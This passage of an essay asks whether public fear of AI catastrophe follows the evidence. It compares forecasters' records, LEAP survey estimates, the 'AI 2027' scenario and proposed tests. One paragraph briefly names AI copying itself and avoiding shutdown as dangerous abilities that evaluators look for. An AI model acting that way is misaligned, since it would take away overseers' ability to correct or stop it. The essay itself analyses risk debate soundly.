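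These misses are a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimate somewhat less, but it is hard to say how much less. If we multiply each group's four probabilities, the results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be very strong evidence if the results were independent, but a single burst of AI progress could have produced all four. The Olympiad result alone gives a ratio of about 4. These results are also evidence about who understands the speed of AI progress, which isn't the same as knowing whether AI will kill people.

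Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so they don't underestimate every kind of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Readers therefore can't yet settle the argument by trusting the group with the better record.

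Forecasters haven't always missed by so much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, for example, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the best AI got 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a set of problems in hacking, which OpenAI's agents did the following summer. Forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low on it.

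### What would change a sceptic's mind

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration that looked more closely at why people disagree. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither group's estimate changed much.

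Ignorance of the other side's case therefore can't explain most of the gap. Part of the disagreement is about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

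Social influence may explain some of the rest. Both groups said it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a respected colleague's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence, but it could also be conformity, which would look the same from the outside. The participants also weren't a random sample. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the project, and its staff and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts.

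Six worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk. They thought this attention had made the danger smaller. The finding is small, but it complicates every test of this kind, because a real danger could make a warning popular, and that popularity could then reduce the danger and make the warning look exaggerated.

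The participants also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Still, the sceptics generally said that real demonstrations would move them when theoretical arguments hadn't. The Hugging Face attack doesn't quite match the question, but it is a real demonstration rather than a theoretical argument. Asking the same 22 people again would be cheap, and would show whether their estimates had changed since the attack. If the sceptics' estimates hadn't changed at all, that would be some reason to doubt that demonstrations move them in the way they said.

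The two sides seem to disagree about the same sort of thing in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. It collected 209 conclusions about existential risk, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones, and compared the premises behind opposing conclusions. Of the basic disagreements it found, 40.1% were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts and only 11.1% about values. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but 19.0% of the basic disagreements.

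LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential mistake leaves no second chance. Future evidence could change either man's mind about how gradual progress is.

That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes popularity will follow the evidence, because evidence can settle a dispute about causes more easily than one about values. But it doesn't show why anyone holds their view. Someone who came to fear AI because all their friends did would still talk about causes and forecasts on a podcast, and Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about motives. The host also chose the guests, presumably preferring people who can argue. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations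 about 196, so the language models probably didn't invent much.

### The latest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May 19 to June 10. It defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

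In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of the same outcome at 12% and the median superforecaster at about 2%. The panels contain different people, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that four years of publicity made experts more alarmed.

The public's answers are harder to reconcile with the idea that people have an exaggerated fear of AI. The panel's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If social forces had pushed public fear far beyond the evidence, one would expect the public's estimate to be higher than the other two. But the public is gloomier about AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42.0% of the public expected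 AI to be good for the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. People may worry about AI more than experts do without expecting it to kill anyone.

Superforecasters also seem to have learned from their mistakes about AI progress. Their median forecast for human-level AI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP participants who answered the same question twice raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The people with the best records changed their minds most, as one would expect if they were following the evidence and not the headlines. But they were estimating how much AI will matter, not how dangerous it is.

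Experts may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR credited a model with 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That matters for the risk estimates too, because the same experts consider a catastrophe about five times as likely if progress is rapid.

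*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* points out that one question asked what share of panelists would pick each scenario of AI progress, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of colleagues to pick the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 99% or only 51% sure of that figure. The institute has since revised its report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's catastrophe estimates don't have this problem, since they take a scenario as given.

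### What 2028 could show

"AI 2027" is one of the few popular doom narratives with a date in its title. It came out in April 2025 and describes AI becoming far more capable than people during 2027, so nobody can fully judge its accuracy yet. In a discussion a few months later, one of its authors said he had believed the timeline was that short, but now saw a 50% chance of it happening by the end of 2028. In a footnote on the scenario's front page, its authors had also said that their median dates were somewhat later than 2027.

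A fair test would grade forecasts separately on how fast AI improved, how AI systems behaved and whether people lost control of them. "AI 2027" could be right about the pace of improvement but wrong about the danger, or a year or two early but otherwise right. To test whether popularity follows the evidence, researchers would also have to grade forecasts from 2025 that hardly anyone read. If a popular scenario got half its claims right, that would look bad on its own, but quite good if the obscure forecasts got only a quarter right.

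Popular forecasts may be too early because people tend to share the most startling ones. Suppose 20 equally well-informed forecasters predict when superhuman AI will arrive, and their dates follow a bell curve centered on 2035 with a standard deviation of five years. The earliest date will typically be around 2026, about 1.87 standard deviations before the average. If people share only that forecast, they will think experts expect superhuman AI almost immediately, even though every forecaster was honest.

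The author's comment replied to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post by Valentine, a member of the online forum LessWrong. Valentine proposed that if 2028 feels much like 2025 did, people who worry about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The post compares their alarm to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Valentine suspects that some of these people are expressing an old emotional pain through a real problem, so the danger always feels as if it is getting worse.

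Valentine admits that the psychology is speculative. Setting a date in advance is still a good idea, because it stops both sides from deciding afterwards what they had expected. Valentine also anticipates the excuse that "AI 2027" failed to come true only because so many people read it, and asks worriers to say now how they would tell that case from an ordinary mistake.

Other forum members objected to the date. One wrote that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, and that "Most people do not expect anything particularly terrible to have happened by 2028!" LEAP's numbers support him. The median expert's estimates for rapid progress were 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Someone who held both estimates and reached 2030 safely would lower the 2100 estimate only to about 9%. Another commenter added that a quiet 2028 would suggest that superintelligence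 is further off, but wouldn't show that it would be safe when it came.

Valentine replied that this missed the point, which was to ask what people would see by 2028 if emotional distress rather than the evidence were behind the focus on doom. Nobody in the discussion gave a very good answer. One possibility is to check whether the expected date stays the same number of years away. Among AI researchers in general, the median date for machines that beat people at every task was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024. One commenter said that in the mid-2000s he expected superintelligence around 2035–2045, had moved away from that view by 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed, and returned to it when something did. We wouldn't expect people caught in an emotional loop to become less worried when progress was slow.

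Valentine's condition is also vague, because the post doesn't define what it would mean for 2028 to feel like 2025. The Hugging Face attack may already mean that it won't. A worrier could say that this cancels the agreement, while a sceptic could say that Valentine predicted the danger would always seem to be growing.

### Which tests to run first

The four-version experiment separates the explanations best, because researchers would control both the fear and the evidence and wouldn't have to guess which one affected people's responses. A few thousand participants would probably be enough. But the experiment would show only how people treat one news story, and a doom narrative reaches them through hundreds of stories.

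Tracking attention over time comes second. It is messier, but it measures the popularity people are arguing about. It would work best with a human panel such as LEAP as the measure of danger. LEAP happened to collect its catastrophe estimates about a month before the Hugging Face attack, so they could serve as a baseline. If the institute asked the same questions again and the experts' estimates had doubled, a large rise in public concern would look reasonable. If the estimates hadn't changed, publicity would be the better explanation for the rise.

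Rewarding judges for accuracy is less useful by itself because it doesn't measure popularity and nobody has found a good way to pay people for being right about extinction. Comparing matched dangers ranks fourth because too few dangers could kill everyone, and AI is unlike the rest.

Dated predictions are the weakest of these tests, although they get the most attention. If nothing terrible has happened by January 2028, people who think the alarm is a social phenomenon and people who predict a catastrophe in the 2030s will both say they expected that.
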